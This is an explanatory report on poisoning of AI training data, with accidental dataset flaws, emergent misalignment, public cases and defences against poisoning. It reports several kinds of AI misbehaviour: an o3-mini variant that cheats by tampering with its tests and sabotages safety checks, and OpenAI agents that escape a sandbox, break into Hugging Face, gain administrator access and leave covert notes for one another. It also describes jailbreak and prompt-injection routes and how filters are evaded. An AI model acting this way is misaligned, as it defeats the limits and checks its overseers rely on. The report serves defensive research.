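Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers training models to diagnose the disease from chest X-rays combined image collections from different places. In some of the combined datasets, the COVID-19 patients were adults and many of the others were young children. A model could score well on these by telling adults from children. Some collections also had images in common, so the same scan could end up in both the training and test data.

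RVL-CDIP has a similar flaw, and Larson and Leach measured its effect. During the lawsuits, someone stamped an identification number on most of the pages, and neighbouring numbers tend to belong to documents of the same type. A classifier given only details of the stamp, such as its position and digits, identified the document type 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Documents from other sources don't have these stamps. When the researchers erased them from the test pages, the accuracy of Donut, a published document model, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%.

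The dataset also contains something close to the kind of backdoor a poisoner would want, but it arose by accident from a placeholder page in an archive. The text of 494 pages includes the words "image not available", and 375 of these pages are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every test page with those words as an advertisement, including 11 pages that had other labels.

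### Training on other models' output

As models write more of the web, later models learn partly from text that earlier ones produced. *Model collapse* is the gradual loss of quality and variety that can follow when this happens repeatedly. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe each round's training data as a mixture:

(1 − λ) × real data + λ × the current model's output,

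where λ is the share that the model wrote. Common patterns survive this process, while rare ones tend to disappear.

Training models on text written by earlier models can erase rare topics while barely changing common ones. Suppose each model only reproduces the frequencies in its training data, and a rare disease appears in 2 of the first model's 10,000 training texts. Each later model trains only on 10,000 texts written by the one before it. There is a 14% chance that none of the first model's texts mentions the disease, in which case no later model can learn about it. The chance that the disease has vanished rises to about 54% after five rounds and 71% after ten. Over ten rounds, the share of texts containing a phrase that starts out in half of them would typically drift by less than two percentage points, so a test of average quality would probably not detect the loss.

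If half of each round's texts came fresh from the real data, about one of them per round would mention the disease on average, so it could return after disappearing. If the developer kept all the original texts and added the new ones, the disease would always stay in the training data. This fits the studies that Xie and Hu review, which find that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and that training is more stable when synthetic data is added to real data instead of replacing it. Xie and Hu also call collapse generally irreversible. Even if a collapsed model can't be recovered, a developer who still has the original data can train a new one.

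These experiments repeat the loop deliberately. They don't show that any commercial model has collapsed, and a developer who keeps real data and filters synthetic data uses a different process. The more realistic danger is that coverage of rare subjects shrinks without anyone noticing.

### How a narrow fault can spread

Bad data usually harms a model at the task the data was supposed to teach, but in *emergent misalignment* the harm spreads to unrelated behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws without any warning. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. The original GPT-4o gave no such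 answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. The insecure code therefore can't be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues think the apparent intention behind the answers matters, so that a model trained to secretly add flaws to a user's program also learns to behave like someone who would do that.

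A careless developer would not accidentally assemble 6,000 answers that are all bad, so Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI mixed good and bad answers in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Misalignment appeared when about 25% of the answers gave subtly wrong health advice, or when about 75% contained insecure code. A badly run project could reach 25% errors, as RVL-CDIP's letters did, although those errors were misfiled documents rather than dangerous advice. When Wang and colleagues used answers written by people instead of a model, broad misalignment appeared only if the trained model had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned from the start. The evidence that ordinary human error causes broad misalignment is therefore weak.

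A faulty grader is a more plausible accident. Wang and colleagues studied a version of OpenAI's o3-mini trained to program by reinforcement learning. Its grading program didn't detect when the model tampered with the tests its code had to pass. By the end of training, the model was trying to cheat about 80% of the time. It still scored zero on the researchers' main measure of misalignment, but it sabotaged safety checks in 33% of the scenarios designed to elicit this, compared with 10% for a model trained with a stricter grader.

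Repairing the insecure-code model took only about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 17.7% to 0.1%. The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity, which they linked to a "toxic persona", that grew stronger even when only 5% of the data was bad and the model's answers still looked normal. They warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to fix.

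Emergent misalignment is also less mysterious than it first seemed. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on the fine-tuning data before training it. They then measured how close each of 822 test questions came to the average of that activity. The closer the question, the more harmful the answer after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would be a perfect match). This figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of each model that worked best. A developer who already suspects the data could use the method to predict where harm will appear and test those questions first, but the method doesn't detect whether the data is bad.

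Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model simply takes on an evil persona. Models they had only instructed to be evil showed no consistent link with distance. They also took the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model's harmful answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. The two faults had evidently changed the models in different ways, so a repair that works for one fault may make another worse.

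Some bad examples also do much more harm than others. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned an open model with 7 billion weights on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the advice barely changed this. Removing the 20% that their calculations rated most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. When they trained on only 5% of the bad advice, or about 300 examples, the rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on which examples they chose.

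An attacker who could make the same calculations would therefore do more harm with the same number of examples than a careless annotator would. But the most influential examples differed from model to model, so an outsider without access to the target model would be worse at choosing them.

### Do accidents make attacks a distraction?

A developer with a limited budget has a good case for fixing labeling errors before defending against attackers. If a data error makes a medical model wrong about one more patient in a hundred, it causes 1,000 extra mistakes among 100,000 patients, while a backdoor that someone triggers ten times causes ten.

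But the attacker chooses those ten cases, and ten chosen bank transfers or military targets can matter more than 1,000 scattered errors. The record is also skewed toward mistakes, because a successful attack may look like a mistake and be recorded as one.

Random accidents show up in average performance, but many real accidents may not, because they repeat the same error throughout a dataset, including the part set aside for testing. People often assume that only attacks go unnoticed in this way.

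| | Random mistakes | Repeated mistakes | A backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Scattered wrong labels | Memos labelled as letters | A rare trigger phrase |
| Visible in an ordinary held-out test? | Usually | Often not, because the test has the same fault | Almost never |
| Visible on data from another source? | Usually | Often | Almost never |
| Who suffers? | Anyone | People or cases like the mislabelled ones | Whoever the attacker chooses |
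| Does it adapt to new checks? | No | No | Yes, if the attacker learns of them |

Several checks work against both mistakes and attacks. A developer who records where each example came from, searches for duplicates and has people read samples of the data may find a careless or dishonest supplier.

Fixing mistakes also makes attacks easier to spot. RVL-CDIP has about 42,000 wrong labels. If an attacker added 250 more, the error rate would rise from 10.51% to 10.57%, and only one wrong label in 170 would be the attacker's. If honest mistakes affected only 0.1% of the pages, or 400 pages, the attacker's 250 would be more than a third of the wrong labels. An investigator would then have a reasonable chance of noticing that the attacker's labels had something in common.

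This doesn't work against clean-label poisoning. A developer who has cleaned up the data still needs to control who can change it and scan the finished model for triggers. Neither measure would have corrected any of the miscategorized memos.

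## Has tampering with training data caused harm outside the laboratory?

Spammers have tried to mislead Gmail's filter, but clear examples involving newer AI systems are hard to find. In a complete example, someone alters data on purpose, the altered data enters a model's training, and the model then causes harm.

Lists of "real-world" cases are often less strict. A review of data poisoning by the Israeli think tank INSS (2026) names four. Two are research: work on Wikipedia and LAION by Carlini and colleagues, who showed that an attack was possible but didn't poison anyone's data, and a 2018 study involving the blood-thinning drug warfarin. The other two, Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the Pravda network, involved the public and appear in the table with the other main candidates.

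| Case | Did someone alter data on purpose? | Did it enter training? | Did it cause harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (2016) | Yes | Probably some of it | Yes, abusive public messages |
| Jailbreak texts and DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Someone published them on purpose, perhaps not to affect training | Plausible but unproven | None recorded |
| Jailbreak texts and Grok 4 (2025) | Apparently not to affect training | Plausible, but search could explain it | None recorded |
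| Pravda network | Yes | It reached a public archive | Some false answers, perhaps all through search |
| Poison Fountain (2026) | Yes | Unknown | None shown |
| Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views (2025) | No evidence of it | Unknown | Possibly some slanted answers |
| Break-in at Hugging Face (2026) | Not in any public model or dataset, as far as is known | No evidence of it | Yes, but not through a corrupted model |
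| OpenAI's research model (2026) | No, but agents broke the rules during training | Yes | It may have contributed to the break-in |

### Tay

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users deliberately got it to post racist messages and deny the Holocaust. Security specialists still cite it as a case of poisoned data. Tay was supposed to learn from its conversations, but some of its worst messages came from users telling it to repeat their words, which requires no training. It isn't publicly known how many of its other offensive messages came from what it had learned.

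Tay is still the closest of these cases to passing all three tests, but it is a poor guide to current models. Their developers usually collect and filter conversations before training on them, so a prankster would probably wait months for a result that Tay's users got in hours.

### Pliny's jailbreaks

A researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" publishes jailbreaks, including a GitHub repository covering more than 25 models. In January 2025, Pliny found that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 would drop its restrictions when prompted to research Pliny's work on "liberating" models and then liberate itself. Banerjee and Aarne present this as proof that attacks on AI integrity are "already occurring in the wild".

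They rely on the original account, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025). Figueroa and Pliny report that the prompt worked without a live internet connection and conclude that R1 must have learned the jailbreaks in training. The timing also matched a July 2024 prediction by Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI. He said that poisoned text would take about six months to affect new models, because developers update their data and retrain only at intervals.

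But Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator didn't inspect R1's training data, and the "confirmation" they list is a post on X in which Figueroa called the case data poisoning. R1 may well have learned about Pliny from GitHub, since developers commonly collect public code from there, but that wouldn't make Pliny's name a trigger. The prompt openly asked the model to break its rules, so it may have worked as an ordinary jailbreak. Figueroa and Pliny could have checked this by replacing Pliny's name with an invented one and seeing whether the prompt still worked, but they report no such comparison.

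The other possible explanation is web search, which was the cause in a very similar case. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes how Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene song lyrics. Pliny said the model's search tool had fetched instructions planted on the internet months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher at Cato Networks, classified this as prompt injection, but added that it could become data poisoning if a model learned from the repositories that held the instructions. For R1, the only evidence against search is the discoverers' statement that the prompt worked offline.

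Banerjee describes a later case involving Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's training data included posts from X, many of them containing Pliny's jailbreaks, and a short tag with Pliny's name was reportedly enough to remove the model's restrictions. Banerjee considers this an accident and knows of no evidence that Pliny has been secretly poisoning public data. The case looks more like a real backdoor than the R1 case does, because the tag contains no instructions.

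However, Grok 4 could also search X while answering. xAI said in July 2025 that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". A tag with Pliny's name could have led it to Pliny's posts in the same way. Testing the tag with search switched off would largely settle whether it worked through training data or search. If it still worked, that would show that public text can create a backdoor in a commercial model even when nobody intends it. Nobody has linked a specific injury or financial loss to either jailbreak.

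### The Pravda network

The pro-Russian Pravda network has published millions of articles on roughly 150 websites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that chatbots were repeating the network's false claims. Banerjee points out that NewsGuard didn't release its prompts, so nobody else could repeat the test. He cites a preliminary study in which only 5% of chatbot responses repeated disinformation. The chatbots rarely referred to Pravda sites, and almost always did so in response to narrow questions about subjects with little reliable coverage. The researchers blamed these "data voids", which poor sources fill by default, rather than deliberate manipulation of training data.

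The two explanations can both be true. Someone who wanted chatbots to repeat a false claim would have a better chance with a subject that nobody else had written about, because little accurate text would compete with the claim. The network may not need to choose such subjects deliberately. If it publishes millions of articles, some will be almost the only ones on their subject.

It is harder to show that any model learned the claims in training. Chatbots sometimes find Pravda pages through web search, which leaves their weights unchanged. DFRLab's count shows only that the articles reached Common Crawl. Researchers could switch off search and ask the same questions of models trained before and after the network grew. A rise in false answers would at least suggest an effect on training. Banerjee concludes that no attack on pretraining data seems so far to have given a model a meaningful political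 bias.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain's organisers launched it in January 2026 and wrote on their website that they wanted to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they consider a threat to humanity. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, explains that they give website owners links to hide in their pages. Crawlers that follow the links receive a practically endless supply of faulty computer code. An anonymous participant told *The Register* that the members worked for major US AI companies.

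Landymore left open how many website owners would take part and whether AI companies could easily filter out the code. Later measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest that such code passes ordinary filters but was still rare. If a developer put all 564 documents they found into a dataset of 260 million, these would make up about one in every 460,000 documents.

A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, but Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, which takes a much larger share of the data. Ordinary programmers also publish a lot of faulty code, so model developers already have to deal with it. The campaign would probably have to grow enormously before anyone noticed an effect.

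By August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* had described a growing movement and warned of collateral damage. If the movement succeeded, people who relied on the models' answers would probably suffer first.

### The model that looked up its owner's opinions

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a publicly available model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4. In July 2025, the programmer Willison (2025) described asking it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok searched X for Elon Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". In another user's test, it looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

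Willison checked xAI's standing instructions for Grok and found nothing about Musk. One instruction was to look for sources representing all sides. His best guess was that Grok had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it looked up Musk's opinion when a user asked for its own. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later and added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

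According to Forethought's summary of the definition, a secret loyalty has to be both intentional and undisclosed. There is no evidence that anyone intended Grok's habit, and users could see the searches. xAI changed only the instructions, but the habit could still have come from training, since instructions can suppress a habit that training produced. Still, nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the training data.

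Later versions of Grok show how little outsiders can infer about a model's training from its behaviour alone. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3's answers from February 2026 with Grok 4.3's from July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers, even when users pressed it once. Grok 4.3 took a position with 34% of strongly liberal users in response to the first test question. It also no longer adapted its views on abortion to suit liberals, but still did so for conservatives.

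The change was in line with Musk's public statements. New training data could have caused it, but so could new instructions or an unplanned effect of retraining, and the study's author doesn't claim to know which. Researchers can't check, because Grok 3 is no longer available to query.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a major site for sharing models and datasets. An intruder who altered a popular base model there could corrupt many other organisations' products, but these agents seem to have been looking only for the answers to their test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. According to its account, quoted in Schneier's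 *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test.

The agents changed other things. According to OpenAI, they uploaded their own datasets, which they used to break in and to pass commands and stolen information. They also edited a private Hugging Face code repository, but the change never became part of the company's working software. Inside OpenAI, they replaced a trusted software package with their own version, which a test computer could have run automatically the next time it started. OpenAI found no evidence that any computer ran it.

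On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's account of that day mentions no change to training data or weights. An agent with such access might be able to change how a test is scored. This would spoil the evidence about how a model behaves, as leaked test data does, without altering the model's weights. If the developer then used the scores to reward a model, the change would amount to tampering with training. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers events only up to 13 July, so it can't confirm OpenAI's account of the 19th.

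The clearest problem with training came earlier, in May, when agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store and found unauthorised routes to the internet. The research model mainly responsible for the July break-in trained while this was possible. If agents were rewarded for tasks they completed with forbidden help, training would have strengthened the habit, much as training with a faulty grader led o3-mini to cheat.

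OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about in early July. On 8 July, agents running the research model found a new way to leave notes. This fits the idea that they had learned the habit in training but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI had also deliberately trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Nobody set out to corrupt the model, so the case fails the first test. But unauthorised activity got into a real training process, and the resulting model took part in a serious break-in. OpenAI stopped training and running it on 25 July.

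### The case for scepticism

There is no publicly confirmed case in which deliberate poisoning of a language model led to a patient's injury, a bank theft or the deception of a government. Researchers have warned about poisoned training data for two decades, and people now rely on language models for medical advice, software and much else. A sceptic would expect at least a few cases by now if the attack were as easy and attractive as some papers suggest. Pranksters and protesters want publicity, so they would have good reason to announce a success.

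For its guide *Data poisoning*, the security company Vectra AI looked for a figure on how often poisoning happens and found none in any analyst report or survey it checked. Vectra AI sells protection, so it has little reason to hide such a figure.

Vectra AI nevertheless says that the threat is no longer theoretical, and mentions malware that researchers found in the most popular trending model repository on Hugging Face in May 2026. Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI* probably describes the same case, in which the security firm HiddenLayer found a repository that impersonated an OpenAI release and downloaded an attacker's code during set-up. HiddenLayer also found six other repositories with almost identical code. The malicious code was in files that accompanied the model, not in its weights. An attacker who can get people to download a model can infect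 their computers immediately, without having to train a backdoor into it.

The laboratory evidence also has a weakness, because many of the most striking results come from experiments in which the attacker controlled the fine-tuning or supplied a large share of the data. Results were often weaker when the attacker had only what an outsider might have. For example, the company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted mostly faded in later training. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents worked reliably, but they only made models produce gibberish.

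Prompt injection is probably the sceptic's best argument, because it can often achieve the same aim sooner and at lower cost.

| | Prompt injection | Poisoning public training data |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the attacker sees a result | Often minutes | Usually months |
| Number of attempts | Many, until someone blocks them | Roughly one per new model |
| Who can be affected | Users whose assistant reads the hostile text | Anyone who uses the model |
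| What stops it | Removing or blocking the text | Retraining or replacing the model |

If a prompt injection works 2% of the time, an attacker who tries it 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success, and can improve the wording between tries. An attacker who poisons web pages instead may wait half a year for a new model and then find that the developer's filters discarded all of them. Kevin Breen of the security firm Immersive Labs told The Stack that it would be incredibly difficult to break into Google's or OpenAI's training data, and much easier to poison the outside sources that models draw on. He is right that breaking in would be difficult, but anyone can publish a page that a developer may later collect.

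Prompt injection can also be more effective than poisoning training data. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, a malicious prompt stopped GPT-4o from recommending vaccination more often than poisoned fine-tuning did.

The comparison applies more to criminals than to intelligence services. Criminals usually want money soon and don't much mind whose it is, while a government may want access to one particular ministry and be willing to wait years for it. If the ministry's assistant reads only internal documents, an outsider has few chances to inject a prompt but might still be able to poison the public data that the supplier used to train the model. Poisoning would also become relatively more attractive if developers learned to block injections reliably.

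### How much do missing reports prove?

Banerjee replies that the most successful sabotage never becomes public. Victims don't like to admit that someone compromised their systems, and attackers have no reason to advertise. He gives two examples that became known. In Operation Merlin, the CIA passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. The Stuxnet program damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. A sceptic could point out that both operations became public despite careful concealment, but we can't know how many others stayed secret.

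There are better reasons to expect that harm from corrupted models in particular would go unreported. A backdoor with a rare trigger passes ordinary tests, and the damage it does can look like ordinary error. The secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted were much easier to find by inspecting the training data than by querying the models. Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's training data, so the developer has by far the best chance of finding tampering and may prefer not to publish what it finds.

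The developer may also fail to recognise what it has found. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test and to their improvised message board, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. The company did not discover that agents had gained administrator access to the software store until an outage in early July, and even then the managers responsible for security incidents didn't realise how important the message board was. A few hundred altered documents would attract much less attention than these agents, which were generating a great deal of activity on the company's own computers.

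How far the lack of reports should change someone's mind depends on how likely a report would have been. Imagine a person who starts with a 20% belief that an attacker has already planted a working backdoor in a widely used commercial model. Let *d* be the chance that the public would have a confirmed report by now if this had happened. Since there is no confirmed report, the probability should fall to

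0.2(1 − *d*) / (0.2(1 − *d*) + 0.8).

| Chance of a confirmed report if it had happened | Probability after hearing of none |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% |
| 25% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

If attacks are hard to detect, a lack of reports lowers the estimate only slightly, but it never raises it. The 20% starting point is invented, and someone who started at 2% would still be at about 1.9% if an attack had a 5% chance of being reported. The difficulty of detection therefore answers the sceptic's objection, but it gives no reason to believe that attacks have happened. Any such reason has to come from elsewhere, such as what attackers want and what they can reach.

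A lack of public reports is stronger evidence against many successful attacks than against a few. If each successful attack had an independent 5% chance of becoming public, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be about 60% for ten attacks but less than 5% for 60. Many hidden attacks are therefore unlikely even if detection is poor, unless the attackers all used a method that nobody can detect.

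Some kinds of damage are also more likely to be reported than others. If poisoning had made a popular model generally much worse, or given it an obvious political bias, users and testers would probably have noticed, so the lack of confirmed cases is good evidence that this hasn't happened on a large scale. But a backdoor meant for one ministry's software might have only a few per cent chance of being discovered, so the lack of confirmed cases is almost no evidence that such attacks haven't happened.

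## How can training data and training runs be protected?

A developer who suspects tampering needs to know which data trained the model and who could have changed it. Developers have to record this before there is any evidence of an attack, because otherwise nobody can recover it later. The simplest protections show only that data hasn't changed since a certain date, so a filter or a person still has to judge whether the data was harmful to begin with. One method has a mathematical guarantee, but it makes the model much less accurate or requires much more computing.

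### Showing that nothing has changed

The basic tool is the hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Some image datasets now list one for each picture. Changing one letter of a document changes its hash completely, so a developer can record the hash of every file on arrival, recalculate it just before training, and find any file that someone altered in between.

An intruder who can alter a file may also be able to alter the list of hashes. A digital signature on the list prevents this, because only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid one. Each entry in a log can also include the hash of the entry before it, so that someone who changes an old entry has to change all the later ones too. If the developer regularly gives the latest hash to an outsider, the outsider can detect even a complete rewrite of the log.

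Banerjee and Aarne also recommend storage whose contents can't be overwritten, copies in several places, and a record of every filter or other change the developer applies to the data. The record should include the address and collection time of each web page and the name of the model that wrote any generated text. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model can pass on hidden traits through text it generates, but only to models that share its base model. A developer with good records could therefore keep a suspect model's output out of the training data for those models.

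Training is harder to record. A finished model has fixed weights, so the developer can check that the computers serving customers hold weights with the right hash. During training the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving everything at every step but expect this to need too much storage. For a model with 13 billion weights, one copy takes about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If the model learns from 260 billion tokens in steps of two million, saving all 130,000 copies would take about 3,400 terabytes.

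A plan that takes less computation is to save a copy of the weights every thousand steps, along with the order of the data and the random numbers, and have an auditor repeat some of the 130 stretches between copies. Each repeated stretch should end at the next saved weights. If someone tampered with a single stretch, an auditor who repeats 13 has a 10% chance of catching it and uses about a tenth of the computation of the original training. The auditor would have to allow for small differences, because training programs usually don't produce exactly the same weights twice. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into training that produces identical weights each time.

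None of these records can show that the data was sound when it arrived. If a developer collects 250 poisoned documents from the web and stores their hashes, every later check will confirm that the documents are intact. The records become useful when someone discovers that one of the documents is poisoned. The developer can then look for others collected from the same site or in the same week, and list every model trained on them.

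### Limiting who can make changes

Separation of duties means that nobody can both make a change and approve it. Banerjee and Aarne want at least two people to authorise any change to training datasets or filters, and the release of any new model. One dishonest engineer or one stolen password is then not enough to get a harmful change approved, provided the second person really examines the request. This is hard when the request is to add ten million documents, because the reviewer can check where they came from and who assembled them but can't read them all.

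The same rule should apply to AI agents that prepare training data. Having a second agent approve the first one's work adds little protection if both share a base model, because a backdoor in that model could affect both.

Filters need guarding too, since an insider who weakens a filter lets poison in without touching the data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing the filter with examples it should catch. If it normally catches 95 out of 100 and one day catches only 60, someone should find out why. They also suggest dividing knowledge of the filters among several teams, so no single insider knows how to get past all of them. They admit this slows the work, may make the filters worse, and gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system.

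Many of these controls slow down daily work, and Banerjee and Aarne think this keeps companies from adopting them. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, distinguishes three levels of security. At the lowest, a company audits its finished models but can't reliably stop someone from swapping a widely used model for another. At the middle level it can also prevent swaps, and at the highest it also keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data. The note's author, an outsider, guessed in January 2026 that the leading companies were at the lowest level. If that was right, an insider could have swapped a model instead of poisoning its training data.

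### Removing suspect examples

Banerjee and Aarne calculate how accurate a filter for web text would have to be. In their example, a model is trained on 100 trillion tokens, and 250 poisoned documents averaging 1,150 tokens each are enough to corrupt it. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant 250,000 for 250 to get through. That is about 287 million tokens, or only 0.00029% of the training text.

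The filter is stronger than this suggests. It multiplies the attacker's work by a thousand, which matters to someone who has to post comments on other people's websites. At the survival rate Graf and colleagues measured for such comments, the attacker would need about 190 million attempts instead of 190,000.

If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents, it also discards 100 billion clean tokens, and only about one in 350 flagged documents is poisoned. This loss would hardly hurt the model, since developers already discard most web text. But the company couldn't investigate 100 million flagged documents one by one, so it might block an attack without learning of it.

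A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes each document has an independent chance of getting past the filter. A filter often either recognises a kind of document or doesn't, so an attacker who finds a kind it misses needs no extra copies. Anthropic's October 2026 stress test showed that harmful training data can pass a safety screen. Banerjee and Aarne also cite the Phantom Transfer attack, which evaded filters even when the defender knew exactly what the attacker was trying to teach the model.

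A defender who has a few confirmed poisons can look for others like them. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested how few confirmed poisons are enough. They used clean-label poisons, in this case images with alterations too slight to notice. In an earlier study they cite, professional inspectors missed more than 86% of such images. Older defences compared the training data with 100 to 10,000 images verified as clean, and several failed badly when less than 1% of those images were in fact poisoned.

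SAGE needs only 22 verified images, two clean ones from each of ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on a separate collection measures how similar each remaining training image is to each of the 22. The program then calculates a score for the image:

score = Σ *gⱼ*e^(τ*sⱼ*) / Σ e^(τ*sⱼ*).

Here *sⱼ* is the similarity to verified image *j*, with a maximum of 1, and *gⱼ* is 1 if that image is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The constant τ determines how much more weight closer matches get. Suppose τ is 13 and a training image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean images. Each poison then counts about 49 times as much as each clean image, and the score is about 0.83. The program removes every training image that scores at least 0.5.

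Han and colleagues tested SAGE on two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The tests used attacks meant to make a model misclassify one chosen picture and attacks that planted a backdoor.

| Collection and attack | Poisoned images found, on average | Attack success without SAGE | Attack success with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one chosen picture | 480–500 of 500 | 15–100% | 0–5% |
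| CIFAR-10, backdoor | Not reported | 90–94% | 13–46% |
| Tiny ImageNet, one chosen picture | 126 of 250 | 30% | 10% |

In the CIFAR-10 tests with one chosen picture, SAGE removed less than 2% of the 50,000 training images, and between a third and a half of those it removed were clean. In one test, a rival method called EPIC reduced the attack's success to 5%, the same as SAGE, but discarded 40% of the data. The backdoor results are weaker, since an attack that still works 46% of the time is a serious threat. The improvement on Tiny ImageNet is uncertain because it comes from only 20 attacks, of which two succeeded instead of six.

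SAGE also reduced accuracy by up to 5.1 percentage points for models trained from scratch. Another defence caused a similar drop after removing only about 200 images, so the missing data may not be the main reason for the drop.

Inspectors must first find the two confirmed poisons that SAGE needs. If 1% of the images are poisoned and inspectors recognise 14% of those, they would have to examine about 1,400 images to find two poisons. With 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, even inspectors who recognised every poison would have to read about two million documents. SAGE therefore seems most useful after an incident, when investigators have found the first few poisons and want to find the rest. Han and colleagues tested it only on images, and not against attackers who knew about it. Such attackers could make the poisons less alike, although each poison might then be less effective.

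### A guarantee from voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, showed how to guarantee a classifier's answer against poisoning without identifying the poisoned examples. The developer splits the training data into parts, trains one model on each, and takes the answer that gets the most votes. A hash of each example decides which part it joins, so adding an example doesn't move any of the others and can corrupt only one model, which changes at most one vote.

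Suppose 1,001 models classify an e-mail, and 700 vote "spam" while 301 vote "legitimate". Each poisoned example can move at most one vote from the winner to the loser. After 199 poisoned examples, the vote would still be at least 501 to 500 for "spam", but the 200th could reverse the result. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part of the training data. The result is safe against 199 additions but only 99 alterations.

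The guarantee holds however cleverly the poisoned examples are designed, and the developer doesn't need clean data to start with. If the models voted 700 to 301 and an attacker had added no more than 199 examples, training on the clean data would have produced the same answer, though that answer could still be wrong. The guarantee also applies to one input at a time, so if the vote on the next e-mail is close, it might cover only two or three poisoned examples.

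The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of images that can be added or removed while the method still guarantees correct answers for half of the test images.

| Training images | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
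|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Digits are easy enough to learn from a few dozen examples, so splitting the data 1,200 ways does little harm. With photographs, using more models weakened the guarantee and lowered accuracy, because poorly trained models disagree and the votes become close.

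Using many models also takes time. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, shortened training by making each model smaller. Sixteen small models took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model, but the small models took about six to eight times as long to classify the test images.

Splitting the training data among many models and having them vote doesn't suit the pretraining of large language models. If a developer split 11 trillion tokens among 1,001 models, each would get about 11 billion. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with about 550 million weights, slightly smaller than the smallest model in the experiment with 250 documents. Even voting together, these models would lack most of what makes a large model useful.

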